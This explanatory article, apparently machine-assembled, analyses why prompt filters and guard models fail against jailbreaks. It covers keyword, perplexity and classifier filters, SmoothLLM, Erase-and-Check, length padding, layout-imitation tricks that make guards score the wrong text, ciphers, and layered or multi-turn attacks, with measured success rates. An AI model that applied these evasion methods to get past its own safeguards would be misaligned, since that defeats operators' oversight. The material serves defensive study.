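# Why Prompt Filters Fail Against Compositional, Many-Shot and Multi-Turn Attacks

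## What a prompt filter is and what it can see

A prompt filter reads what a user sends to a large language model and either passes the message on or blocks it. The filter is separate from the model, so an operator can tighten, retrain or replace it without changing the model. Companies use filters because training alone does not make a model decline every harmful request, and because a filter is quicker to change than a model once somebody finds a gap. Engineers often call the whole group of checks around a model "guardrails", and the prompt filter is the outermost of these checks.

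Users who want a forbidden answer have to get past both the filter and the model. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its rules forbid. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works across most of the forbidden questions in a domain. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, OpenAI expects some universal jailbreaks to exist for any model of this kind. Its stated aim is to make attackers spend considerable time and effort finding one.

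In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, whereas in prompt injection a third party hides instructions in a web page, an email or a file. The model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, so it acts on the hidden instructions as if the user or the operator had given them. The user is then usually the victim. Usage varies, and OpenAI calls the third-party kind "indirect" injection and uses "direct" injection for a user's attempt to override the operator's instructions, which overlaps with jailbreaking. The attacks in the following sections all come from the user.

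### The path of one message

Suppose a school gives its pupils a chat assistant that is allowed to explain a topic, quiz a pupil or comment on a draft, but not to write essays that a teacher will grade. A pupil types, "Write my graded history essay on the causes of the First World War."

In the simplest setup, the input filter receives only that sentence. The request explicitly names the forbidden thing, so the filter blocks it, the pupil gets a stock refusal, and the main model never runs.

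If the filter had let the sentence through, the main model would have received much more text than the filter did: the school's standing instructions (the system prompt), every earlier message in the conversation, including the model's own replies, and then the new request. After the filter, the system depends on refusal training, which teaches the main model to decline harmful requests.

If the model writes the essay after all, an output filter checks the reply before the pupil sees it. Developers give these filters different inputs. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of jailbreak guardrails, notes that Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta, considers the user's prompt together with the reply. In the experiments of *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a harmfulness scorer named Jev received the reply without the prompt. The school's filter would need the prompt, because a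 competent essay on 1914 is harmless text and only the request reveals that a pupil means to hand it in.

Account monitoring comes last and uses the record of many conversations. OpenAI can send accounts that cross set risk thresholds to deeper automated review, and sometimes to a human reviewer, and may then restrict or ban them. At the school, this would be a teacher noticing that one pupil has asked for essays thirty times in a week.

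Large deployments blur these stages. For biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI runs a fast classifier over the messages in a conversation to check only whether the topic is sensitive. If it is, a second model, which the company calls a safety reasoner, determines where the generated response falls in a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high.

A stateless filter judges only the current request, while a stateful filter also uses earlier requests. The filter's designer cannot always choose between the two. For example, OpenAI has a separate monitor that watches for its models acting outside a user's instructions. Some requests from outside software reach this monitor without an identifier linking them to a conversation. The monitor still checks each of these requests, but it cannot combine them into one history or pause the conversation they belong to.

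### Four families of input filter

Wang and colleagues sort guardrails by mechanism into rules, statistical or trained models, and large language models. Separating statistical models from trained ones gives four families.

Keyword lists are the oldest kind of filter and the one that takes the least computation. The filter blocks any message that contains a word, phrase or pattern on the list. The school might add "write my essay", for example. An operator can see at once why the filter blocked a message, but a pupil can get past it by wording the request differently.

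Statistical tests measure a property of the text, usually perplexity, and block anything that scores beyond a threshold. Perplexity is a measure of how improbable a sequence of words is according to a language model. Some automated attacks append gibberish to a request, which gives it a very high score. The pupil's plain English sentence passes regardless of its content because its perplexity is low.

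A guard model is a separate trained classifier, often much smaller than the main model, that labels text as safe or unsafe. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) describes a current example, Meta's Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters and labels text using the hazard list of the industry body MLCommons. Homework is not on that list, so the school would have to train a guard on its own examples. A trained guard can still change its label when only the wording of the text changes.

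Finally, an operator can give a general language model the message and the rule in plain words, and have it act as judge. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) addresses a problem close to the school's, keeping an assistant within its intended purpose. The paper found that a specially trained classifier did well on the assistants in its training data but worse on new ones or when the boundary moved, and chose a language model with a written description of the boundary instead. Such a judge costs more to run, and it can assess only the text the operator gives it.

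Keyword lists and statistical tests are surface filters. They classify text by its wording or statistics, usually one message at a time, rather than by what the exchange will produce. Guard models and language-model judges can in principle do better, but they also act as surface filters when their verdict depends on the phrasing of a single message.

Operators often chain the filter families to save money. The pipeline in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) runs pattern matching first, then a small classifier on a CPU, then a larger model on a GPU. Each stage can block, allow or escalate the prompt. Chaining can also help because different filters make different mistakes. On one test set, only 23% of two classifiers' errors overlapped. But all three stages read the same prompt, so a chain like this adds no information about the rest of the conversation.

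### Measuring filters and attacks

Recall is the share of harmful cases that a filter catches, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports both for three unnamed commercial cloud platforms in *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* It finished its tests before 10 March 2025 and set every filter to its strictest level. It sent each platform 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 single-message jailbreaks that had worked in earlier tests.

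| Platform | Jailbreaks blocked at input | Harmless prompts blocked at input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 (53%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| 2 | 112 (91%) | 6 (0.6%) |
| 3 | 114 (92%) | 131 (13.1%) |

Platform 3 caught two more jailbreaks than Platform 2, but also 125 more harmless prompts. Of its 131 mistakes, 95 were mathematics questions, which would make it unsuitable for a school.

Many filters produce a score, and the operator picks the threshold above which the filter blocks. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls the band of mostly harmless requests that it knowingly blocks a "safety margin", and it made this margin larger for Claude Fable 5 than for its earlier models. A recall figure therefore means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold. For this reason, *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What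 the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) set every filter to flag exactly 1% of 10,000 harmless chat prompts before comparing what they caught.

The attack success rate describes the system as a whole. It is the share of attempts that end in a forbidden output, as judged by a stated method. Wang and colleagues write the condition for one success against an input filter as a conjunction. With P for the prompt, R for the model's reply and G for the attacker's goal, an attack succeeds only if

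filter(P) = allow **and** judge(R, G) = true.

A filter can thus miss an attack that fails anyway. On the platforms that Unit 42 tested, the output filters caught at most two harmful replies, partly because the model had refused many of the prompts it received. Karne concludes that catching a request the model would have refused adds nothing, and that the only misses that matter are on requests the model would answer. Recall over all harmful requests can therefore overstate how useful a filter is.

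Attack success rates also depend on choices unrelated to the attack, such as which judge, usually another program, decides whether it succeeded. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, gave eight judges from published work the same replies to the same attack. The measured success rate against Llama 3 ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while a human annotator put it at 5.0%. The judges that gave the lowest and highest rates also disagreed on whether Llama 3 or the older Llama 2 was easier to attack, though the human labels showed little difference. Part of the problem is how much text a judge is given. OpenAI's moderation classifier scored each reply without the request, and counted some refusals as successful attacks because they mentioned bombs.

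The question set also affects the measured success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, reviewed 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a large jailbreak evaluation and found that one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts on political activities, they judged that only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered. A test with many such questions produces a high success rate for any attack, and even when no attack is used.

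Then there is the number of tries. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

With p at 1% and K at 392, the chance of at least one success is about 98%. The figure 392 comes from a real comparison, in which researchers allowed their own method 392 replies per question and a rival method one, and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues also gave the 160 prompts to a version of Llama 2 without a jailbreak, drawing 50 replies to each at a very random setting. For 83% of the prompts, at least one reply counted as a success. A pupil can get the same advantage by pressing "regenerate" repeatedly. OpenAI's measure for attacks that run over several messages accounts for repeated tries. Given a budget of n attempts, the model passes only if it withholds unsafe help in all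 n.

### Three ways past a check on one message

The pupil's blunt request failed because a single, plainly worded sentence contained everything needed to judge it. A filter that checks only one message can miss harm in three ways.

*The text is disguised.* The pupil asks for the same essay in a language the filter handles badly, or as a speech by a character in a story. The message still contains the whole request, but in a form the filter does not recognise and the main model can still follow. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues collected 1,364 attack conversations from a challenge with 48 students and sorted the techniques into seven families, including fictional framing, persuasion and encoding. Attackers often combine several techniques in one prompt.

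*The harm lies in the combination.* The pupil asks for a thesis statement, then for a sample paragraph on the alliance system, then for one on the July crisis, and pastes the answers together. A teacher might approve any one of these requests. No single message contains the violation, so a filter that classified each message correctly would allow them all. OpenAI lists the same pattern among the threats it plans for in cybersecurity, where a user can spread permissible steps over several sessions, accounts and products.

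*The context changes how the model responds.* The pupil might open with a long series of invented exchanges in which an assistant writes graded essays, then put the real request at the end. Or the pupil might spend an hour moving from a discussion of the war to an outline, and then to full sentences. The main model reads all of this and becomes more likely to comply, but the wording of the final request does not show that effect. Giarrusso and colleagues observe that in gradual conversations the intent often becomes explicit only late, and that developers have mostly tested their defences on single messages. Late in such a conversation, the pupil's message may be just "carry on", which is all that a stateless filter receives.

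## Filters that judge wording and text statistics

### Keyword lists

A keyword filter usually converts a message to a standard form, such as lower case, then searches it for each entry on its list. Suppose the school's list contains "write my graded". The filter blocks "Write my graded history essay", as intended. It also blocks "Why won't you write my graded essay?", which only asks about the rules. It allows "Turn these notes into the essay Mr Hall wants on Friday".

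Kanwat (2026), in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, measured both kinds of error. He placed a fixed list of English patterns in front of a guard model to catch messages that imitate the layout of the guard's own instructions. The combination stopped every attack in the styles that the list covered. In a test with new styles, 23% of the attacks got through, all with labels in Spanish or Chinese. The list by itself also flagged 55% of a set of harmless forms, FAQs, chat logs and similar text. A longer list would catch the Spanish and Chinese labels, but somebody has to anticipate each language and layout, and every new pattern can also match harmless text.

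### Perplexity thresholds

To measure perplexity, a filter splits the message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses a reference language model to compute the probability of each token given the ones before it. For a message x of n tokens, the perplexity is

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) ),

where the sum runs over all n tokens. If the reference model gives every token a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50.

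A perplexity threshold works against attack strings that a program has built. The best-known such program, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), adds a suffix to a harmful request and repeatedly changes the suffix's tokens to make the model more likely to comply. The search doesn't reward readable text, so the suffix becomes a run of tokens that rarely follow one another. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) cites a measurement by Alon and Kamfonas in which nearly 90% of GCG strings had a perplexity above 1,000. The pupil's request has low perplexity because common words in a normal order are easy to predict, whatever the request is.

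An example in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) shows that perplexity follows meaning only loosely. With GPT-2 as the reference model, "This film is good" scores 137, "This film is bad" scores 237, and "This film is goodd" scores 1,045. Alon and Kamfonas found that a threshold near 1,000 worked best against GCG strings. On these scores, that threshold would block a harmless sentence because of one typo.

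A single typo matters less in a longer message because the formula averages over all the tokens, but this averaging can also hide an attack. If 180 tokens of ordinary prose with a perplexity of 30 are followed by 20 tokens of gibberish with a perplexity of 5,000, the whole message has a perplexity of only about 50. A windowed filter avoids this by scoring short stretches of the message separately.

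*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested both versions against a search that also rewarded low perplexity. The resulting strings almost always passed the whole-message filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one, and pushing perplexity any lower made the attack ineffective. The paper still calls perplexity filtering "heavy-handed" when used alone. One reason, given in Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), is that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, so a pupil at the school who pastes in an algebra problem could trigger the filter. Google also found that the threshold worked very well against an automated attack that produced unreadable text but poorly against one that produced readable text.

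### Guard models and learned shortcuts

Developers train a small guard model on messages labeled "safe" or "unsafe", adjusting its weights until its scores match the labels. The trained guard converts each new message into tokens and computes a probability that the message is unsafe. The threshold for blocking is often 0.5.

Some guards are language models that answer a question. Shieldstral, which has 3 billion parameters, receives an instruction and a yes/no safety question from the operator, followed by the text to check. Its score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If the school's guard gave "yes" a probability of 0.60 and "no" 0.15, the score would be 0.80 and the filter would block the message. Such guards miss many harmful messages even when nobody is trying to fool them. At a threshold of 0.5, Shieldstral missed half of Kanwat's 600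 harmful test items, and the smallest version of Llama Guard 3 missed 38%.

Training rewards any feature that predicts the label, whether or not the feature has to do with harm. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, write the condition as

I(φ(x); z) ≫ I(intent(x); z).

Here z is the label, φ(x) is a surface feature of the prompt, such as a particular word, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If most of the school's examples of cheating contain the word "essay" and few harmless examples do, the guard can match the labels by detecting "essay". It will then tend to block "How long should an essay be?" and pass a request to turn notes into finished paragraphs.

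*InjecGuard* (2024) identified this problem in guards that detect prompt injection. Attack examples often contain the word "ignore", and two well-known guards classified a harmless sentence as malicious because it contained that word. Li and colleagues later tested five guards on 113 harmless prompts with such trigger words, then tested the guards again with those words removed from the prompts.

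| Guard | Harmless prompts flagged, with trigger words | Same prompts, trigger words removed |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The paper's abstract reports a larger effect, an increase of up to 50 percentage points, but for these guards that figure comes from comparing the 113 prompts with a different set of harmless prompts. Removing the trigger words from the same prompts better isolates their effect. In that test, the words account for most of Prompt Guard 2's false alarms and more than half of ProtectAI's. They account for only about a fifth of Lakera Guard's, so something else about these prompts, perhaps their topic or phrasing, must cause the rest.

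Several current guards do much better on this kind of test. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard flagged 3.5% of harmless prompts containing three trigger words and Llama Guard 4 flagged 2.7%, but IBM's Granite guard flagged 10.6%. These models mainly detect harmful content rather than injected instructions, so their results don't show how much injection detectors have improved.

A model can also learn to use a word's position as a shortcut. Li and colleagues gave pairs of harmless multiple-choice questions to a Llama 3 model fine-tuned to resist injection. It refused 6% of the questions placed first and 90% of those placed second. Attack examples often put the injected instruction last, so a late position is a useful clue during training.

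Shortcuts cause misses as well as false alarms. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) explains that an attack without the usual cues resembles the harmless training examples, so the model lets it through. A classifier can also rely on cues to which dataset a prompt came from. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) identified a prompt's dataset with 96.6% accuracy using features inside a language model. In a classifier of malicious prompts trained on such features, 28% of the most important ones were shortcuts. Some of these separated attacks from harmless prompts well when every dataset was included in training, but not when one was left out. The remaining features carried over better, so the classifier had also learned something about attacks.

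*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that Qwen3Guard-8B correctly classified 91% of prompts from public benchmarks but only 34% of 145 newly written ones, a gap that fits this account. One of the Granite guards lost only 6 percentage points on the new prompts, so the gap may not be due just to their being harder.

### SmoothLLM and Erase-and-Check

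Two defences from 2023 come with mathematical guarantees against attacks that add text to a harmful request. Both guarantees depend on assumptions about the added text.

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) builds on the observation that changing a few characters in a GCG suffix usually stops it from working. The defence makes N copies of the prompt and randomly changes a percentage q of the characters in each. The main model answers every copy, and a judge marks each answer as harmful or harmless. If more than half are harmful, SmoothLLM returns one of the harmful answers. Otherwise, it returns a harmless one. SmoothLLM is more than a prompt filter because the model has to run N times before the defence can decide.

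Suppose the pupil adds a machine-made suffix to the request for a graded essay. Random changes would probably break the suffix, while "Write my graded histoqy essay" remains readable, so the model sees the plain request and refuses. If α is the probability that a single altered copy fails to produce a harmful answer, the probability that the defence succeeds is

Σ C(N, t) · α^t · (1 − α)^(N−t), summed from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N.

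With ten copies, this comes to 99.4% when α is 0.8 but 0.2% when α is 0.1, because the vote amplifies whichever outcome is more common.

The guarantee depends on a high α. Robey and colleagues therefore assume that the suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails if at least k characters in the suffix change and works otherwise. Their attack prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, including 95 in the suffix. Changing 10% of the characters alters 16, about nine of them in the suffix, which is enough if k is five. If the pupil instead asks for the essay as a speech by a character in a story, there is no fragile suffix. The story is still readable with 16 wrong letters, so α stays close to the model's own refusal rate.

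SmoothLLM worked well against the attacks it was designed for. Without it, GCG succeeded on 98% of attempts against the open model Vicuna and 51% against Llama 2. With more than six copies of the prompt and random character swaps, both rates fell below 1%. Against PAIR, in which a second language model writes readable attack prompts, SmoothLLM cut the success rate by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5 but only by half on Vicuna and GPT-4. The defence also lowered accuracy somewhat on harmless tasks. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 70.3% with 20 copies and 5% of characters changed.

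Even for GCG, the k-unstable assumption is too strict. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured how often GCG attacks on Llama 2 still worked after k random character swaps and fitted the curve

success(k) ≈ 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

The rate falls below 5% by six changes but levels off at 1.3% instead of reaching zero. They propose a weaker assumption, that an attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε once k characters have changed, and derive a weaker guarantee from it. An operator has to estimate k and ε for each model and attack, and the guarantee still applies only to attackers who do not adapt to the random changes.

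Erase-and-Check, from Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, does not depend on fragility. It runs a safety filter on the whole prompt, then deletes the last token and runs it again, then deletes the last two, and so on up to d tokens. If the filter flags any version, the procedure blocks the prompt. Suppose the pupil adds 12 tokens of gibberish and d is 20. The twelfth deletion leaves exactly "Write my graded history essay", and if the filter recognises that sentence, the attack fails. For a harmful prompt P and any suffix s of at most d tokens, the theorem states that

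E[erase-and-check(P + s)] ≥ E[filter(P)],

where each function is 1 if it flags the text and 0 if it does not, and E is the average over the harmful prompts. In words, the procedure catches at least as large a share of the attacked prompts as the filter catches of the original ones.

The defence therefore works only if the added text is short and sits at the end, and if the filter recognises what remains. The headline results measure the filter's accuracy on harmful requests with nothing added. Accuracy was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT, a small classifier that Kumar and colleagues trained and tested on 120 harmful prompts. The deletions still matter, because without them DistilBERT missed every harmful prompt when a 20-token suffix had been optimised against it. The suffix version of the procedure also let through at least 97% of safe prompts.

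Kumar and colleagues extended the guarantee to text inserted elsewhere, but the number of versions of the prompt to check grows quickly. Covering up to six tokens scattered anywhere in a prompt took an average of 28 seconds per prompt. None of these versions helps with the character's speech, because deleting its ending just leaves a shorter speech, and no deletion turns it back into the blunt request.

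### An audit with fluent requests

In August 2026 Pratap and colleagues published a test of these defences against fluently written attacks. They ran six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters on a local computer and gave them 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources. Most of the prompts used role-play, invented personas, hypothetical scenarios or rewording. The researchers used Llama Guard 3 to classify whether each reply meaningfully complied, and three people checked a subset of its labels. Before looking at the data, the researchers wrote down the assumption behind each defence and the pattern they expected if the attacks violated it. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

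| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-Check | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 4 | 11 | 1.2 |
| Phi-4 | 24 | 38 | 20 | 11 |
| Granite 4.1 | 56 | 49 | 43 | 52 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 13.33 | 15.17 | 13.16 | 11.53 |

Two more defences rewrote the prompt, one by paraphrasing it and the other by masking words and having the model fill them in. Their mean success rates were 16.00% and 10.66%. The audit also tested a conversation monitor, but against multi-turn attacks, so its result is not comparable.

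The means combine results from very different models. Four of the six refused every prompt without any defence, so no defence could improve their results. Protection could therefore be measured only on Phi-4 and Granite, and neither came close to the attack success rates below 1% that SmoothLLM had achieved against GCG.

The results match the predictions about wording. Erase-and-Check had the same success rate, 13.16%, whether it deleted 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt, as expected if the harmful meaning runs through the whole text. The perplexity detector flagged none of 3,000 records because the attacks scored no higher than ordinary prompts. A threshold low enough to catch them would also block most harmless messages.

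Pratap and colleagues also conclude that defences can backfire. Their main example is Phi-4, where SmoothLLM raised the attack success rate from 24% to 38%. They suggest that misspellings disturb the surface patterns that trigger a refusal while leaving the request readable. If SmoothLLM had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 3% of the time (p ≈ 0.03). But the audit makes 30 such comparisons without correcting for their number, so one or two results at that level would be unsurprising even if no defence had any effect.

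Judging by other entries in the table, the runs probably differed in something besides the defence, such as the generation settings or the way the judge scored the replies. Erase-and-Check can only pass or block a prompt, so it cannot turn a refusal into a harmful answer. Yet DeepSeek went from 0% without a defence to 11% with it. With 100 prompts in each condition, the test that gave 0.03 for Phi-4 gives a p-value below 0.001 for this increase, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

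The perplexity filter raises the same doubt. Phi-4's success rate fell from 24% to 11% even though the detector never flagged a prompt. The audit reports that a second check, a token-ratio heuristic, "filtered" 803 of the 3,000 records. If "filtered" means blocked, the heuristic could explain some or all of the fall, but the audit does not report how those records affected the success rate. The heuristic cannot explain why Gemma's rate rose from 0% to 5% under the same filter.

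SmoothLLM changes the prompt, so it could have made Phi-4 less safe. But the comparison sets one undefended reply per prompt against a majority vote over ten replies, and voting alone can change the measured rate of harmful replies. If Phi-4 complies with a prompt 70% of the time, a majority of ten replies will be harmful 85% of the time, but if it complies 30% of the time, a majority will be harmful only 5% of the time. Voting can therefore raise or lower the average, depending on how many prompts have compliance rates above half and how many below. Robey and colleagues also noticed that some judges count a confused reply to a garbled prompt as a jailbreak, though the audit used a different judge. Scoring several undefended replies per prompt by the same vote would have given a fairer baseline.

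The claim that defences backfire is therefore unproven, but the finding that they gave little protection is more secure, since differences of 10 or 15 points between runs could not hide a fall from 56% to below 1%. In 283 of the 1,800 records in the Erase-and-Check column, every shortened version of the prompt counted as unsafe. Kumar and colleagues define the procedure so that it should block such a prompt, but the audit counts 91 of these records as missed attacks, so it may not have scored the procedure by their rule.

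The audit's attacks were also non-adaptive, meaning that the prompts came from public collections and nobody adjusted them to get past a particular defence. An adaptive attacker should do at least as well against the filters, and might also succeed against the four models that refused everything, since developers have had the best chance to train against public prompts.

### Verdicts that change with length

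A guard model can flag a malicious request in a short message and miss it in a longer one. *Overflip* (He, Lin et al., 2026) tested nine small guards on 100 short malicious prompts, then on much longer messages made by repeating each prompt. Five of the guards changed their verdict from malicious to benign, at rates of 8% to 92%. The first change came after an average of 2,600 to 9,400 tokens, depending on the guard. Repetition adds no new content, so it should not change the verdict of a guard that judges the request itself.

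The likely cause is that developers commonly train small guards on inputs of up to 512 tokens, then rely on the way the model represents positions to handle longer ones. Some designs group distant positions into broad ranges, so the guard loses the exact position of a distant word. He et al. also found that the guard's attention settled on repeated structural tokens instead of the words that carried the request.

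The grouping of positions cannot be the whole explanation, because one of ProtectAI's guards changed its verdict on 8% of prompts, while another of its guards with the same type of architecture never did. He and colleagues also inferred the position schemes from the guards' behaviour rather than from documentation.

Padding prompts with unrelated harmless sentences changed all 92 verdicts on one version of Prompt Guard 2, while repetition changed 71. But a prompt also has to work on the main model. GPT-4.1 Mini accepted 41 of the repeated prompts that got past the guard and 28 of the padded ones, because padding more often led it to misunderstand the request. For Llama 3.1 8B, the paper's main results list 33 repeated prompts and 6 padded ones as accepted. Its detailed breakdown lists 13 repeated prompts as accepted and 33 as refused, so the correct comparison is probably 13 to 6.

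An operator could cut every message to 512 tokens before the guard reads it. That would stop simple repetition but leave the rest of the message unchecked. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), most guard models have a fixed window of 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, so an operator has to decide what to do with anything longer. If the school's filter reads only the first 1,024 tokens, a pupil can paste in a long set of history notes and ask for the graded essay at the end, where the main model will read the request but the filter won't.

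HaloGuard uses overlapping windows instead. It checks tokens 1 to 1,024, then 513 to 1,536, and so on to the end. This covers every token, and the overlap makes it less likely that a boundary splits a request. A message of 10,000 tokens needs 19 checks instead of one. Larger steps between windows reduce the number of checks but also the overlap. HaloGuard still judges each window separately, so an attacker can try to spread a request so widely that every window looks harmless.

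### Verdicts on the wrong text

Guards that answer a question can also judge the wrong part of their input. Such a guard receives the operator's question and the user's message in one stream of text, often with plain-text labels marking where each begins. Kanwat found that a message can imitate this layout to add what looks like a second task, with a harmless text to judge. Shieldstral's score then mostly reflected the harmless text, and the filter passed the whole message, including the original request.

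Kanwat tested 75 harmful requests that Shieldstral flagged on their own. The imitation got all 75 past the guard, while an instruction to disregard the earlier text got none past. This suggests that the guard was scoring different text rather than following an instruction. A second experiment with 39 requests supports this. Every request passed when the added task contained a harmless text, and none passed when it contained a harmful one.

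On a larger benchmark, the variant that worked best against each of five guards got between 93% and 100% of the items that the guard had originally flagged past it. Kanwat chose those variants after seeing the results, which favours the attacker. The same explanation does not fit every guard, because ShieldGemma passed about as many requests with a harmful added text as with a harmless one, and part of the effect on Llama Guard 3 came from having any text at the end. The study did not test whether a main model would answer the requests that got past the guards.

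Kanwat's repair trains the guard to give a message at least the score of its most harmful part. For a message c with parts s, the training target is

target(c) = max( f₀(c), max f₀(s) ),

where f₀ is the score from the original guard, and the inner maximum runs over all the parts. If the pupil's request scores 0.95 and the added text 0.02, the target for the whole message is at least 0.95. The rule also keeps the score of the complete message, so the guard does not lose harm that appears only when the parts are together. The repaired guard itself reads the whole message in one pass and does not need to divide it into parts.

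The repair cut the attack success rate on Shieldstral from 75% to between 0.8% and 1.6% when tested on attack styles and added texts that were absent from training. It had little effect on ordinary messages, and it did not improve the guard's basic accuracy, because the training target comes from the guard's own earlier scores. The repaired guard still caught only about 47% of harmful messages in an ordinary test. On Llama Guard 3, the repair cut attack success from 82% to 2.5%, but the guard then flagged 22.5% of harmless messages that contained an imitation task with a harmless text, up from 2.4% before the repair.

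The attacks behind those results all placed the imitation after the request, as nearly all the training examples did. Kanwat then tested an adaptive attacker who could see the repaired guard's score and keep revising the message. This attacker got 47 of 50 requests past the guard, usually by moving the added text to the front. Marking the message's boundaries with special tokens that users cannot type reduced the number to 34. For 26 of the 47 requests, adding ordinary harmless text that did not imitate the guard's layout also worked.

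## Several disguises in one prompt

A large model can interpret many kinds of text that a small filter cannot. If the pupil writes the essay request in a simple cipher, the large model may decode it while the filter detects only odd strings of letters. The pupil can also layer disguises, for example by writing the request as a story and then translating it. Layering is one form of compositional attack, and the other is splitting the task into separate requests.

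### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

The usual explanation of why disguises work comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). The paper studied refusal training rather than filters and proposed two causes for the training's failures.

The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. An attacker can write a prompt in which refusing would mean breaking a harmless-looking instruction. The pupil might say that the essay is an example for a lesson on spotting cheating, so that helping seems cooperative.

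The second is mismatched generalization. A model learns from a wide range of text, including rare languages and encodings, but the examples that teach it to refuse cover a much narrower range. It may therefore understand an encoded request without having learned to refuse one.

Mismatched generalization also applies directly to guard models, because they too learn from a limited set of examples. A small guard may also be unable to decode the prompt at all. Competing objectives matter less for a classifier that only outputs a label, but a language model acting as a judge also follows instructions and could be vulnerable to them.

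Wei and colleagues tried 28 attacks on 32 harmful prompts and labelled the replies by hand. The table shows how often three simple techniques worked separately and together.

| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% |
| First technique using competing objectives | 22% | 0% |
| Second technique using competing objectives | 25% | 16% |
| Encoded request | 34% | 38% |
| These three combined | 56% | 66% |
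| Most successful combination tested | 94% | 84% |

On Claude, the three techniques used separately succeeded at most 17 times in total, but the combination succeeded on 21 prompts, so only the combination worked on at least four of them. The GPT-4 figures do not show this, because trying the three techniques one after another might have succeeded on as many prompts. The best combinations also worked on 93% and 89% of a separate set of 317 prompts.

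These rates are for models from early 2023 and are weak evidence about current ones. A comparison with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo is more relevant today. That model failed to understand most of the encoded requests and gave unclear replies to 91% of them, so an attack that worked on GPT-4 didn't work on it. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect, which they called "safety-capability parity". A filter built on a less capable model will miss requests it can't decode.

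### What guard models can read

Recent tests of guard models show the same gap. In *Unread or Unenforced?* (September 2026), Zhang, Feng and colleagues put 100 harmful prompts into 19 encodings and gave them to Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) and WildGuard (7 billion). Neither guard blocked more than two of the 100 prompts in any genuine cipher. Both did much better on some disguises that only alter the characters, such as inserting invisible ones between the letters. But when the letters were replaced by the wide forms used in East Asian typesetting, Llama Guard blocked 85 prompts and WildGuard blocked none.

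A guard can miss an encoded request because it cannot decode it, or because it decodes it and still labels it safe. More training on labels can fix only the second problem. To tell the two apart, Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier, or probe, to detect harmful content from a guard's internal activity on plain text, then applied it to encoded prompts. When the prompts were encoded with invisible characters, the probe found harmful content in about 8% of those that Llama Guard passed and about 7% of those that WildGuard passed.

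The method could not establish whether the guards detected harm in prompts written in cipher. Zhang and colleagues rejected an early result suggesting that Llama Guard detected the harm in 77 of 100 prompts in one cipher but blocked none of them. They judged it an artefact of the probe because the general model from which Meta built the guard could not decode that cipher at all. The general models behind the two guards failed completely on 12 and 14 of the 19 encodings, so the more likely explanation for many of the misses is that the guards could not decode the prompts.

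Adding an encoding to an existing jailbreak also gets more prompts past a filter. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) started with 1,097 jailbreak prompts, of which 34% passed Llama Guard 2. After encoding, 66% to 88% passed, depending on which of five encodings was used. ShieldGemma, a smaller guard from Google, passed 79% of the original prompts and 78% to 92% of the encoded ones. Wang and colleagues call this measure the pass guardrail rate, and distinguish it from the attack success rate. *TrajGuard* (2026) did measure attack success, and found that Llama Guard 3 protected all four tested models poorly against cipher prompts.

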